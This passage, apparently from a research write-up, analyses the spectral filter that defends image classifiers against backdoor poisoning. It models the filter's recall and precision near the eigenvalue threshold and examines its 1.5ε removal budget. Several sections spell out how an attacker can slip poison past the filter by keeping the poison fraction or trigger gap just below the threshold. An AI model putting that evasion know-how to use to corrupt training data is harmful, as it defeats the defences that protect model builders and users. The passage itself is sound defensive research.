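| Poison fraction ε | Smallest detectable gap | Gap needed for D = 3 | Overlap at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9σ | 3.5σ | 0.73 |
| 10% | 3.1σ | 4.3σ | 0.49 |
| 4.8% | 4.4σ | 5.3σ | 0.32 |
| 1% | 9.4σ | 9.9σ | 0.09 |

With two equal groups, the eigenvector must match the true direction quite well to separate the groups by three standard deviations. At a poison fraction of 1%, an overlap of 0.09 is enough, an angle of about 72°. The eigenvector then preserves less than a third of the 9.9σ gap, which still leaves the groups about 3σ apart.

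The last two columns also show how quickly the filter's performance changes when poison is rare. At 1%, the gap needs to be only about 5% above the minimum for D to reach 3. Just below the minimum, D is zero. An attacker who can reduce the gap slightly could therefore go from losing many of the poisoned examples to losing almost none in particular. (The spike in the bottom row is only about 10% above the threshold, not far outside the blurred region, so its numbers are less reliable than the others.)

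Rare poison is still no easier to find, because at a fixed gap a smaller poison fraction means a weaker spike. Rare poison also needs a somewhat larger D, because it must be distinguished from a larger clean group. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.3 standard deviations above its centre, while the top 10% starts at 1.3. But the required D grows slowly as ε falls, whereas D² at a given overlap and spike strength is almost inversely proportional to ε.

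### A check against results on clustering

Statisticians have studied the case ε = 1/2 in detail, as the problem of sorting points into two equal clusters. The usual model places the cluster centres at +m and −m, so the gap is 2‖m‖ and the spike strength is ‖m‖². A clustering method assigns each point to a group according to the sign of its projection. If the separation formula is right, a point ends up in the wrong group when its noise exceeds half the distance between the centres, which happens with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D/2. At ε = 1/2,

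D²/4 = (θ² − γ)/(θ + γ)

Abbe and colleagues proved that the share of misclassified points is at most about exp(−SNR/2), where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is ‖m‖⁴/(‖m‖² + d/n), or θ²/(θ+γ) in the notation used here. The chance that a normal variable exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the separation formula gives the same rate with D²/4 in place of SNR. SNR and D²/4 differ by γ/(θ+γ), which is always less than 1. The theorem applies when SNR is large, so this difference doesn't affect the leading behaviour and the two results agree.

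The −γ in the numerator matters only for weaker signals. It makes D fall to zero at the BBP threshold, where SNR is still positive. The random-matrix formula is therefore more useful for a filter that operates near the threshold, as in the running case.

Löffler and colleagues found a simpler error rate, exp(−‖Δ‖²/8), for clusters that are far apart in a space whose dimension is at most comparable with the number of points. This also fits, because when θ is much larger than γ, the overlap is close to 1 and D is close to ‖Δ‖, as if the direction were known. Their theorem allows more than two clusters and covers ordinary PCA without changing the diagonal.

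Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp Optimal Recovery in the Two Component Gaussian Mixture Model*, proved that no method can do better when the centres are unknown. The lower bound on the error uses the same ratio as Abbe and colleagues' upper bound. Ndaoud also found how far apart the centres must be for a method to sort every point correctly:

‖m‖² = σ² (1 + √(1 + 2d/(n log n))) log n

With n points, the expected number of mistakes is about n exp(−SNR/2), which falls to 1 when SNR = 2 log n. Solving θ²/(θ+γ) = 2 log n for θ gives Ndaoud's expression. For 5,250 points in 4,096 dimensions, split into equal halves, the required gap is 8.5σ, compared with 8.3σ if the direction were known, so errors in the eigenvector hardly matter for this task. They become important only when d exceeds about n log n, which is 45,000 here.

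Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, showed that noise can affect the left and right singular vectors of a data matrix very differently. When the dimension is much larger than the number of points, the vector with one entry per point may be accurate even when the vector with one entry per dimension is not. Earlier theorems used a single bound for both, which was too pessimistic for the more accurate vector. They applied their separate bounds to clustering and derived matching upper and lower limits on the error.

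The two overlap formulas show the same effect. With γ = 100 (a hundred dimensions per point), equal groups and θ = 30, the overlap β² between the computed and true directions is 0.21, an angle of 63°, while the sample-side overlap α² is 0.86. D is 5.0, and fewer than 1% of the points end up in the wrong cluster. In the running case, β² is slightly higher, at 0.23, but D is only 2.4.

Abbe and colleagues explain that when ‖m‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4) but much smaller than √(d/n), one can sort nearly all the points correctly without being able to estimate m. This is because many directions separate the groups, and these need not be close to m. With 100 dimensions per point, the computed eigenvector is very noisy, but the noise is spread over so many directions that it adds little to any one projection.

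These comparisons test the formula only for equal groups. The poison fraction enters D only through the spike strength and the conversion of θ back into a gap, and both are exact in the two-group model. The overlap theorem holds for any fixed poison fraction, so the formula should be as accurate at 5% as at 50%, provided the class contains enough poisoned examples for the large-data limit to approximate it well.

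### Methods that know the poison is rare

PCA uses only variances. A defender usually has good reason to assume that most examples in a poisoned class are clean, and a method that used this assumption might rank the examples better than PCA does.

There is a limit to how much better. Suppose that a defender has to judge one example and somehow knows the correct labels of all the others. They could estimate the mean gap by subtracting the clean average from the poisoned average. The squared cosine between this estimate and the true gap is close to θ/(θ+γ), so projection on it gives

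D² = θ² / [(θ + γ) ε(1−ε)]

Ndaoud proved that, for equal groups and a centre in an unknown direction, this kind of estimate is the best possible use of the other labels. A method without labels has less information, so it can't do better. PCA's D² is this estimate's D² multiplied by 1 − γ/θ². For a strong spike this factor is close to 1, which is why Ndaoud and Abbe and colleagues could both conclude that missing labels barely reduce accuracy. Near the threshold the factor is close to zero. In the running case it is 0.39, and knowing the other labels would raise D from 2.4 to 3.8.

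A method can recover some of this difference by repeating two steps. It guesses which examples are poisoned from their current scores, then uses those guesses to compute a better direction. Ndaoud's procedure does this for equal clusters. It starts with the signs of the entries of q, multiplies them by the dot-product matrix with its diagonal set to zero, takes the signs of the result, and repeats. Abbe and colleagues later proved that the starting guess has the best possible error rate for strong signals, but in Ndaoud's simulations the repeated version made fewer errors than PCA alone.

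In *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016) compared PCA with the best possible method, using calculations from statistical physics that were not fully rigorous. Their algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), alternates between estimating the cluster centres and using Bayes' rule to compute each point's cluster probabilities. It also corrects for the influence that each estimate has on itself. A set of equations called state evolution predicts how accurate the estimates become.

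PCA fits into the same framework. Lesieur and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to a Bayesian method that treats the labels as Gaussian variables, ignoring that they take only a few values. Solving their equations for two equal clusters gives the same D as the separation formula, which is a further check on the formula.

In simulations with two equal clusters and 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, PCA and AMP started to work at the same signal strength, and their accuracy was nearly identical above it. With 20 equal clusters, each holding only 5% of the points, AMP was considerably more accurate close to the threshold.

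Lesieur and colleagues did not study one small group inside a large one, but their equations extend to it. One only has to replace the assumption of equal clusters with the correct proportions. Let Q be the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions, and let r be the accuracy of the label estimates, on a scale from 0 for pure guesses to 1 for certainty. The equation for the direction is

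Q = θr/(γ + θr)

For PCA, r is θQ/(1+θQ), and solving the two equations gives Q = β². For a method that knows the proportions, one computes r by applying Bayes' rule to two bell curves of unequal size, at a separation of √Q ‖Δ‖. Starting from a very small Q and alternating between the two equations leads to these predictions for the running case:

| What the method knows | Squared cosine with the true direction | Separation D |
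|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the labels (PCA) | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| The poison fraction, the size of the gap and the noise level | 0.54 | 3.7 |
| The labels of all other examples | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| The direction of the gap | 1 | 5.0 |

In the two-group model, a Bayesian method that uses the fact that the poison is rare can do much better than the plain PCA score, and almost as well as a method given the labels of the other examples. PCA weights every example in proportion to its projection, so 5,000 clean images all add noise to the direction. The Bayesian method gives almost no weight to examples with small projections, which are mostly clean, and estimates the direction mainly from the few that are probably poisoned. With equal clusters there is no large group to ignore, and the advantage nearly disappears.

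At the threshold, PCA's separation rises continuously from zero, but the Bayesian method's separation jumps to a substantial value if poison is rare enough. Expanding the state-evolution equations for small Q shows that, at γ = 0.78, this jump occurs when the poison fraction is below about 14%. *Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation* (2017) describes both behaviours in a related problem, dividing a network into two communities, where the error changes smoothly at the threshold for some parameters and jumps for others.

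A jump usually comes with what physicists call a hard phase just below the threshold, where the data contain enough information to identify the groups but AMP can't find them without a good initial guess. Lesieur and colleagues consider it plausible that no fast algorithm can. A defender with a few confirmed poisoned examples might have such a guess.

These gains depend on the defender having the right model. The prediction of 3.7 assumes that the defender knows the poison fraction, the gap and the noise level, and that the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Real representations don't satisfy the last condition, and a method that focuses on a few extreme examples could select an unusual group of clean images instead of the poisoned ones.

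## The 2018 spectral filter and its 1.5ε rule

The spectral filter comes from work in robust statistics that assumes nothing about the poisoned examples, whereas the Bayesian method needs a model of them. In that field's standard problem, an adversary replaces a fraction ε of a sample with any points they like, and a statistician must estimate the mean of the original distribution. For several such problems, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first fast algorithms whose error doesn't grow with the dimension.

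### Cut-offs chosen from the tail of the scores

Suppose the clean points are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. A typical clean point is about √d from the mean, so the adversary can place bad points at that distance without any of them standing out. If they all lie in the same direction, they move the sample mean by about ε√d. But a small group can move the mean that far only if many of its points are far out in one direction, and this raises the variance in that direction above 1.

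The 2016 filter looks for this extra variance. It computes the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and if the top eigenvalue is close enough to 1, it returns the sample mean. Otherwise it projects the points on the eigenvector and searches for a distance T at which

share of points farther than T + δ from the mean > 8 exp(−T²/2) + a small correction

The term δ allows for error in the sample mean. At most a fraction of about 2 exp(−T²/2) of the clean points should lie beyond the cut-off, so when the inequality holds, most of the points beyond it are corrupted. The filter discards every point beyond the cut-off, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. The number of points it removes depends on how heavy the tail is, and with enough data an uncorrupted sample loses almost no points.

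"Enough" here means on the order of d/ε² points, ignoring logarithms, or about 1.8 million in the running case. With 5,250 points, noise alone would trigger the filter. In a class with no poison, the top eigenvalue would be about 3.55, and the projections on its eigenvector would have a standard deviation of 1.9 instead of 1. With ε set to 4.8% and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the rule at T = 4 allows about 0.5% of the points beyond the cut-off, but about 0.7% would lie beyond it. The filter would discard nearly 40 clean images and start another round.

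Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) reported in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that the constants in the 2016 algorithm were so cautious that a direct implementation often removed no outliers. They therefore adjusted a constant in the tail bound and reran the filter until it discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points, where ε is the assumed poison fraction. The filter still used a tail bound to set the cut-off, but ε now largely determined how many points it removed. When they knew only that the clean data had bounded variance, they had no formula for the tail, so they drew the cut-off at random, with higher values more likely. On average, this still removes more corrupted points than clean ones.

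Their synthetic tests of mean estimation used far more data than a defender has. With 400 dimensions and ε = 10%, they drew 400,000 points, for an aspect ratio of 0.001. They also added artificial points to the genetic data of 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. The filter removed most of the artificial points but also some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the sample were from Turkey, and this kind of filter can't distinguish a rare but genuine group from a corrupted one.

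### The algorithm step by step

Jerry Li, a co-author of both papers, then worked with Tran and Mądry on the backdoor filter. Their algorithm takes a training set, a network with random initial weights, and an upper bound ε on the poison. (In their pseudocode ε is a number of examples, although it is a fraction in their theory.) The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poison.
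2. Take all the examples with one label and compute their representations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average representation and stack the results in a matrix M, with one row per example.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, because that matrix is MᵀM/n.
5. Give each example an outlier score, its squared projection on v.
6. Remove the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores.
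7. Do the same for every other label, and pool the examples that remain.
8. Train the network again on this pool, from a new random start. The old weights already contain the backdoor.

Step 6 uses a fixed budget instead of searching for a cut-off, so a defender doesn't need to know how the scores of clean images are distributed. That distribution would be hard to work out for a trained network. The filter runs only once, so it never recomputes the eigenvector after removing the worst outliers.

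The algorithm doesn't check whether a class contains poison, so it removes as many images from a clean class as from a poisoned one. With ε set to 250, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 of the 50,250 in total. At most 250 of the removed images are poisoned, so precision over the whole dataset can't exceed 6.7%, though it can reach 67% in the attacked class. A defender who can identify the attacked class can avoid most of this loss by filtering only that class.

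### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues support the filter with a lemma about two distributions, one for clean representations and one for poisoned ones. They call the distributions ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off t, measured from the class mean along the top eigenvector, such that

- less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie farther out than t, and
- less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie closer in than t.

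According to the lemma, such a cut-off exists if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Neither group has to be Gaussian. Multiplying both sides by ε(1−ε)/σ² turns the condition into one on the spike strength:

θ ≥ 6(1−ε)

In the running case, this means a spike strength of at least 5.7 and a mean gap of 11.2σ. The BBP threshold is far lower, at a spike strength of 0.88 and a gap of 4.4σ, but exceeding it guarantees only that the eigenvector carries some information, whereas the lemma guarantees nearly complete separation.

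**The eigenvector is roughly aligned with the gap.** As in the two-group model, the distance between the means adds ε(1−ε)(u·Δ)² to the variance along a unit vector u, while the variance within the groups adds at most σ². Along Δ itself, the distance between the means alone adds ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². The top eigenvector v must have at least as much variance as that, so

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)²

Dividing by the left-hand side and rearranging gives β² ≥ 1 − 1/θ. If ε is below one half, the lemma's condition makes θ at least 3, so the overlap is at least 2/3.

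By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction σ²/t² of any distribution with variance at most σ² lies farther than t from the mean. Setting t = σ/√ε makes this fraction ε, so a band of half-width σ/√ε around each group's projected mean contains all but at most a fraction ε of that group. If the bands don't overlap, a cut-off between them separates the groups.

The bands stay apart if the projected gap is a little more than 2σ/√ε. The extra is needed because the scores measure distance from the class mean, which lies slightly toward the poisoned side. For small ε, the alignment step guarantees a gap of about 2.2σ/√ε. Working through the inequalities shows that this is enough when ε is at most about 5%. At 10%, the constant 6 would have to be about 7.4 for the same argument to work. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them.

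Chebyshev's inequality holds for distributions of every shape, so its bound is very loose for ordinary ones. In the running example, each band extends 4.6σ from its centre. The inequality allows up to 238 of the 5,000 clean images to fall outside, but with Gaussian noise almost certainly none would.

### How much data the theory needs

The lemma uses the true top eigenvector, which a defender doesn't have. Tran and colleagues give a finite-sample version in an appendix that holds with probability at least 9/10. It requires a slightly larger gap, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε, and a sample size n of order d log n/ε.

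With 4,096 dimensions and a poison fraction of 4.8%, the theorem would require n to be about 1.2 million even if its unspecified constant were only 1. That is more than 200 times the size of a poisoned CIFAR-10 class, so the theorem does not cover the experiments.

The requirement is so large because the proof bounds the sample covariance of each group separately, and the poisoned group has only εn points. The proof works only if the sample variance within that group stays below 1.25σ² in every direction. For 250 points in 4,096 dimensions, noise alone produces a largest variance of about 25σ².

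Most of this requirement comes from the method of proof. In the two-group model, the formula for β² gives an overlap of 0.86 at a spike strength of 5.7 with just 5,250 images. The groups are then about ten standard deviations apart along the computed eigenvector, so the filter would separate them almost perfectly.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Each attack took images from one class, added a trigger (a coloured pixel, an X or an L), and labelled them as another class. The attacks covered eight pairs of classes, such as airplanes labelled as birds and cats labelled as dogs.

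The table below combines the full results for 18 attacks, each tested with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. Recall and precision follow from the published number of survivors and a budget of 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images. Tran and colleagues also tested VGG, an older network design, but only with 500 poisoned images, because 250 often failed to install the backdoor.

| Runs | Poisoned images | Left after filtering | Recall | Precision |
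|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 250 images, attack success below 90% (6 runs) | 1,500 | 113 | 92.5% | 61.6% |
| ResNet, 250 images, attack success above 95% (12 runs) | 3,000 | 3 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet, 500 images (18 runs) | 9,000 | 19 | 99.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG, 500 images (18 runs) | 9,000 | 47 | 99.5% | 66.3% |

The filter came close to the highest possible precision of two thirds in most runs. The worst result was for an attack on the bird class, where 57 of 250 poisoned images survived. Recall was 77% and precision was 51%, so nearly half of the 375 removed images were clean. With 500 poisoned images and the same trigger, only 7 survived, and recall rose to 98.6% and precision to 66%.

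The extra poison strengthened the spike, and the gap may have grown too, since the attack's success rate rose from 74% to 90%. The first two rows of the table suggest that the gap matters, because every run there had 250 poisoned images, but nearly all the survivors came from attacks that the network had learned less well. A network that responds strongly to a trigger probably also gives the poisoned images more distinctive representations, so the filter works best against the most effective backdoors.

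The 57 poisoned images that remained after filtering did little harm. After retraining, the network misclassified 2.0% of the test images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

These results are somewhat favourable to the filter because the experimenters knew which images were poisoned. They set the budget from the true number of poisoned images, and they reported results for the layer where the filter removed the most poison on average, which a real defender can't measure.

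Tran and colleagues also tested whether variety among the clean images would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added poisoned automobiles. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead labelled poisoned pets as automobiles, at most 6 poisoned images remained.

### Checking the lemma against published measurements

The paper reports a few measurements of the representations for two attacks: planes with a grey pixel labelled as birds, and cars with a brown pixel labelled as cats. These measurements are enough to calculate whether the lemma's condition held. The calculation below uses them but is not in the paper.

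Adding the poisoned planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.194. This shift equals ε‖Δ‖, so the gap follows once ε is known. The measurements do not come with a number of poisoned images, but 500 fits them and 250 does not. With 250 images, the gap would be 130 and would add a variance of 767 along its own direction. The largest variance of the poisoned class in any direction would be only 496, which is a contradiction. With 500 images there is no such conflict:

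| Calculated for 500 poisoned images | Planes labelled as birds | Cars labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Variance added along the gap | 384 | 539 |
| Top variance, clean images only | 285 | 207 |
| Top variance, clean and poisoned | 473 | 645 |
| Squared gap | 4,640 | 6,520 |
| Squared gap that the lemma requires | 18,800 | 13,700 |

The lemma's σ² must be at least as large as the top clean variance. On that basis, the bird attack's squared gap was only about a quarter of what the lemma requires, and the cat attack's was about half. The bird attack had a spike strength of 1.35 and needed 5.45. Yet in every ResNet attack on the bird class with 500 poisoned images, the filter caught at least 493.

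The calculation assumes that all the measurements for an attack come from the same trained network and that the published singular values belong to the centred data matrix M. The paper's text indicates that they belong to M, although a caption mentions the covariance matrix. The other singular values support this reading. The second and third values for the poisoned bird class (1,207 and 1,130) are close to the first and second for the clean class (1,194 and 1,116), so the poison seems to have added one new direction to M while barely changing the others.

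The filter could succeed without meeting the condition because the lemma covers the worst case, in which the clean data varies as much along the eigenvector as along any other direction. The bird class's measured top variance of 473 is the sum of the variance within the groups and the variance due to the distance between their means. If the variance within the groups is as large as 285, the projected means are 48 apart and the separation D is 2.8. If the eigenvector points exactly along the line between the means, they are 68 apart, the variance within the groups is only about 90, and D is 7.2. The true value of D should be between 2.8 and 7.2, provided the poisoned images vary no more than the clean ones. For the cat attack, the range is 5.1 to 7.8.

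The spike strength of 1.35 can't be used directly in the overlap formula, because the formula assumes equal noise in every direction. The value 285 is the clean variance in the most variable direction, and the variance along the gap may be much smaller.

### Where the factor 1.5 came from

Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the suspected amount of poison in their algorithm but give no reason for the factor. Their discussion of the lemma describes removing only a fraction ε, which they say essentially guarantees catching all the poison.

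The definition of separability doesn't support either number. In the running case, it allows up to 238 clean images beyond the cut-off, and all of them could score higher than the poisoned ones. Removing 250 images might then catch as few as 12 poisoned ones, and removing 375 might catch only 137. To be sure of removing everything beyond the cut-off, a defender would need a budget of nearly 2ε.

In the four published reviews of the paper by Tran and colleagues, no reviewer asked about the factor of 1.5. The reviewers were more concerned about clean subgroups within a class, attackers who adapt to the filter, and the use of a single dataset. One also noticed that the paper calls 250 images enough for a backdoor in one place but not enough for its two example attacks in another.

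The 1.5ε rule may have a precedent in the 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, where the search for a cut-off stopped once the filter discarded between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. The upper limit is the same as the 2018 budget, and Li worked on both papers. But the earlier rule aimed to remove about ε and accepted at most 1.5ε, and neither paper connects the two numbers.

Hayase and colleagues later used the same factor for their own defence and for the ones they compared it with, citing the 2018 paper. They tested other removal budgets only with their own scoring method, for which removing more than εn examples made little difference to the amount of poison caught.

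Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, described the default as a threshold at the 85th percentile, which removes a fixed 15% of the class instead of a multiple of the suspected poison. That 15% equals 1.5ε only if ε is 10%. They had added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones, so the threshold removed 135 images, or 1.35 times the actual poison.

Software libraries also include the filter. BackdoorBench's *defense.spectral* module follows the same sequence of extracting representations, scoring them and retraining. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module has separate settings for the expected share of poison and the multiplier, with defaults of 33% and 1.5, which together mark 49.5% of each class for removal. A defender who left both settings unchanged would discard about 2,600 of the 5,250 images in the running case.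 Even if these included all 250 poisoned images, precision would be below 10%.

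## What the overlap predicts for recall and precision

The 1.5ε rule sets how many examples the filter removes, and the separation D determines how many of those are poisoned. Together they predict recall and precision from the spike strength θ, the aspect ratio γ and the poison fraction ε. No published paper appears to have made this calculation for the spectral filter, but it follows from the overlap formula and the 2018 algorithm.

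Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, came closest. They worked with the gradients of the loss with respect to an image's pixels rather than with representations, but they used the same two-group model and also projected the data onto the top eigenvector. They then split the projections into two groups with a clustering algorithm and proved a bound on the number of examples in the wrong group. In the notation used here, the bound is proportional to (1 + 1/θ)/‖Δ‖. It contains unspecified constants, so one can't calculate recall from it. It also changes smoothly with θ, with no transition at √γ.

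A closer precedent comes from signal processing. In *The Performance of a Matched Subspace Detector*, Asendorf and Nadakuditi (2013) studied a detector that decides whether a measurement contains a signal or only noise, using an estimate of the possible signals from limited, noisy training data. They used random matrix theory to calculate how accurate the estimate is, and from that accuracy they predicted the detection rate at each false-alarm rate. Simulations of moderate size confirmed the predictions. The calculation for the filter similarly predicts recall and precision from the eigenvector's accuracy, but the filter scores the same examples that produced the eigenvector.

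### Solving for the cut-off

Dividing every projection by the standard deviation of the noise doesn't change the ranking. The group means are then D apart, and the class average is at zero. Clean and poisoned projections both follow normal distributions with variance 1, with means −εD and (1−ε)D respectively.

The filter squares the projections, so it removes examples at both ends. Let t be the cut-off, and let Q(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The recall R and the false-positive rate F, which is the share of clean examples that the filter removes, are

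R = Q(t − (1−ε)D) + Q(t + (1−ε)D)

F = Q(t − εD) + Q(t + εD)

The rule requires the removed examples to make up 1.5ε of the class:

εR + (1−ε)F = 1.5ε

The left side falls steadily as t rises, so exactly one cut-off satisfies this equation. The cut-off has no closed formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error.

With ε = 5%, γ = 0.8 and θ = 1.2, the separation is 2.6, so the clean group is centred at −0.13 and the poisoned group at 2.47. The solution is a threshold of t = 2.03. About 67% of the poisoned examples and 4.4% of the clean ones lie beyond it, and together they make up 7.5% of the class.

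### The ceiling on precision

The filter removes a fraction 1.5ε of the data, and a fraction εR of the data is both poisoned and removed, so precision is R/1.5 for any separation, aspect ratio or noise shape. Precision therefore cannot exceed 2/3, even with a perfect eigenvector and infinite data, and it adds no information once recall is known.

Rearranging the budget equation gives the fraction of clean examples the filter discards, F = (1.5 − R)ε/(1−ε). At 5% poison, that fraction is 7.5% when the scores are useless and 2.6% when they are perfect.

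The budget, not the eigenvector scoring, causes the ceiling. Chan and Ong's clustering step determines how many examples to flag without a preset budget. In 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images, their published detection rates imply precision between 73% and 99% and recall of at least 84%.

### Predictions at 5% poison

The table gives the predictions for γ = 0.8 and ε = 5%. The last column assumes a class of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned.

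| Spike strength θ | Mean gap | Overlap | Separation D | Recall | Precision | Poisoned left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 or less | 4.3σ or less | 0 | 0 | 7.5% | 5% | 231 |
| 1.0 | 4.6σ | 0.11 | 1.5 | 34% | 22% | 166 |
| 1.2 | 5.0σ | 0.27 | 2.6 | 67% | 44% | 83 |
| 1.4 | 5.4σ | 0.38 | 3.3 | 85% | 56% | 38 |
| 1.6 | 5.8σ | 0.46 | 3.9 | 94% | 62% | 16 |
| 2.0 | 6.5σ | 0.57 | 4.9 | 99% | 66% | 2 |

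In the first row, the scores are unrelated to the poison, so the filter does no better than removing 7.5% of the class at random. Another method might do better. For mixtures of many equal clusters, *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) shows that some method can find the clusters below the BBP threshold, but conjectures that no fast method can.

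The eigenvector doesn't have to be very accurate. An overlap of 0.46, or an angle of 47°, is enough to catch 94% of the poison. More than half of the removed examples are poisoned once the overlap passes about 0.31, or 0.11 with 1% poison.

In the running case, with a gap of 5σ, D is 2.4 and the predicted recall is 61%. The filter removes 152 poisoned images and 223 clean ones. The remaining 98 poisoned images could well be enough for a partly working backdoor, judging by Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel attack.

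Some of that loss comes from squaring the projections. About 141 of the 223 discarded clean images lie on the opposite side of the class average from the poison, where a defender has no reason to look. If the filter removed 375 images from the correct side only, recall would rise from 61% to 74%. A defender can usually tell which side that is, because a small, distant group gives the projections a longer tail in its own direction. In the running case, the resulting skewness is more than ten times its random error. (Clean representations may be skewed too, in which case the longer tail could be the wrong one.)

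### Why the transition is abrupt when poison is rare

Recall starts to rise when θ passes √γ. To see how quickly, write θ = √γ + w in the formula for D². For small w, its numerator θ² − γ is about 2√γ w, and the factor θ + γ in its denominator is about √γ(1 + √γ). Solving for w gives the distance above the threshold at which the filter reaches a chosen separation:

w ≈ D² ε(1−ε)(1+√γ)/2

The width w of the window between failure and success is therefore nearly proportional to the poison fraction. For D = 3 and γ = 0.8, w is 0.40 at 5% poison, 0.084 at 1% and 0.0085 at 0.1%. The threshold is 0.89, so the spike has to exceed it by about 45%, 9% and 1%, respectively, for filtering to succeed.

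The window for a given recall narrows slightly more slowly, because rare poison needs a larger D. To reach a recall of 90%, the spike must exceed the threshold by 68% at 5% poison, by 17% at 1% and by 2.4% at 0.1%. The spike strength grows with the square of the gap, so at 1% poison an 8% increase in the gap raises recall from 1.5% to 90%.

An attacker can also cross the threshold by changing the amount of poison. The next table varies the number of poisoned examples in a class of 5,000 with γ = 0.8, and keeps the squared gap at 40σ², so the means are 6.3σ apart.

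| Poison fraction | Poisoned examples | Spike strength θ | Separation D | Recall | Poisoned left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0.78 | 0 | 3% | 97 |
| 2.5% | 125 | 0.98 | 1.9 | 36% | 80 |
| 3% | 150 | 1.16 | 3.1 | 77% | 35 |
| 4% | 200 | 1.54 | 4.2 | 95% | 9 |
| 5% | 250 | 1.90 | 4.7 | 98.5% | 4 |

Recall rises from 3% at 2% poison to 77% at 3% poison. The last column shows that the attacker who adds the most poison has the least left after filtering. At this gap the threshold is about 114 poisoned examples, and an attacker who stays just below it gets about 110 past the filter. If the attacker added 136 more, only four would get through. These figures assume that the gap doesn't depend on the amount of poison. A real network that sees more examples of a trigger may respond to it more strongly, which would make the extra poison even easier to catch.

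Finite data make these changes more gradual. When d and n are in the thousands, the blurred region extends about 6% to either side of the threshold. That is narrow compared with the window at 5% poison but several times wider than the window at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the smaller of d and n would have to be around a million for the blurred region to shrink to the width of the window. Below that size, the formula predicts roughly where the filter starts to work, but not how steeply recall rises.

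The smooth start of the curve also depends on the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the overlap falls to zero at the threshold if the density of the noise's singular values vanishes no faster than in proportion to the distance from its upper edge. Noise with equal variance in every direction meets this condition, because its density vanishes as the square root of that distance. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) develops the theory for two classes of random matrices in which the transition is a jump. Clean representations have unequal variances and may have a different edge, so a real filter's recall could rise even more suddenly than in the table.

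### Two runs with the same trigger

Two of the bird-class attacks by Tran and colleagues allow a rough check. The filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images in the first and 7 of 500 in the second.

A recall of 77% in the first run corresponds to a separation D of 3.0. If the two-group model holds and γ is 0.78, the mean gap must have been 5.3σ. If the poison doubles and the gap stays the same, the spike strength rises from 1.27 to 2.32, the eigenvector becomes more accurate, and D rises to 4.3. The predicted recall is then 96.5%, which would leave 17 poisoned images. The actual recall was slightly higher, at 98.6%.

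Suppose instead that the eigenvector had already been perfect in the first run. More poison could not have improved it, so D would have stayed at 3.0. The recall would then have been only about 80%, leaving around 100 poisoned images. (It would have risen a little from 77% because the budget grows with the poison.)

The comparison fits a noisy eigenvector much better than a perfect one, but it isn't conclusive, because the second attack was more successful and the gap may have grown too. The gap would have had to grow by nearly 60% to explain the result without any improvement in the eigenvector.

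### Estimating recall from the top eigenvalue

A defender doesn't know θ, but the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance depends on it. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give the inverse of that relation. If λ is the top eigenvalue in units of the noise variance, and λ is above the edge at (1+√γ)², then

θ = [λ + 1 − γ + √((λ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ)] / 2 − 1

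They assume Gaussian data and no more dimensions than samples. Lee and colleagues showed that the same inversion works for any ratio of dimensions to samples and for other distributions with a finite fourth moment.

Suppose that γ is 0.8 and the top eigenvalue is 3.90. Then λ + 1 − γ is 4.1, the square root is 1.1, and θ is 1.6. A defender who believes that 5% of the class is poisoned can then calculate, without using labels or looking at any images, that the separation is 3.9 and the predicted recall is 94%.

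Donoho and colleagues studied 26 ways of measuring the error in an estimated covariance matrix. For many of them, the best correction shrinks the eigenvalue more than inversion does, to compensate for the error in the eigenvector's direction. A defender who wants only θ doesn't need this extra shrinkage, and the error in θ from inversion shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2).

The prediction still requires a value for the poison fraction ε, because a small group with a large gap and a larger group with a smaller gap can produce the same eigenvalue. At θ = 1.2, predicted recall is 67% if ε is 5% and 87% if ε is 2.5%, assuming the defender sets the budget correctly in each case.

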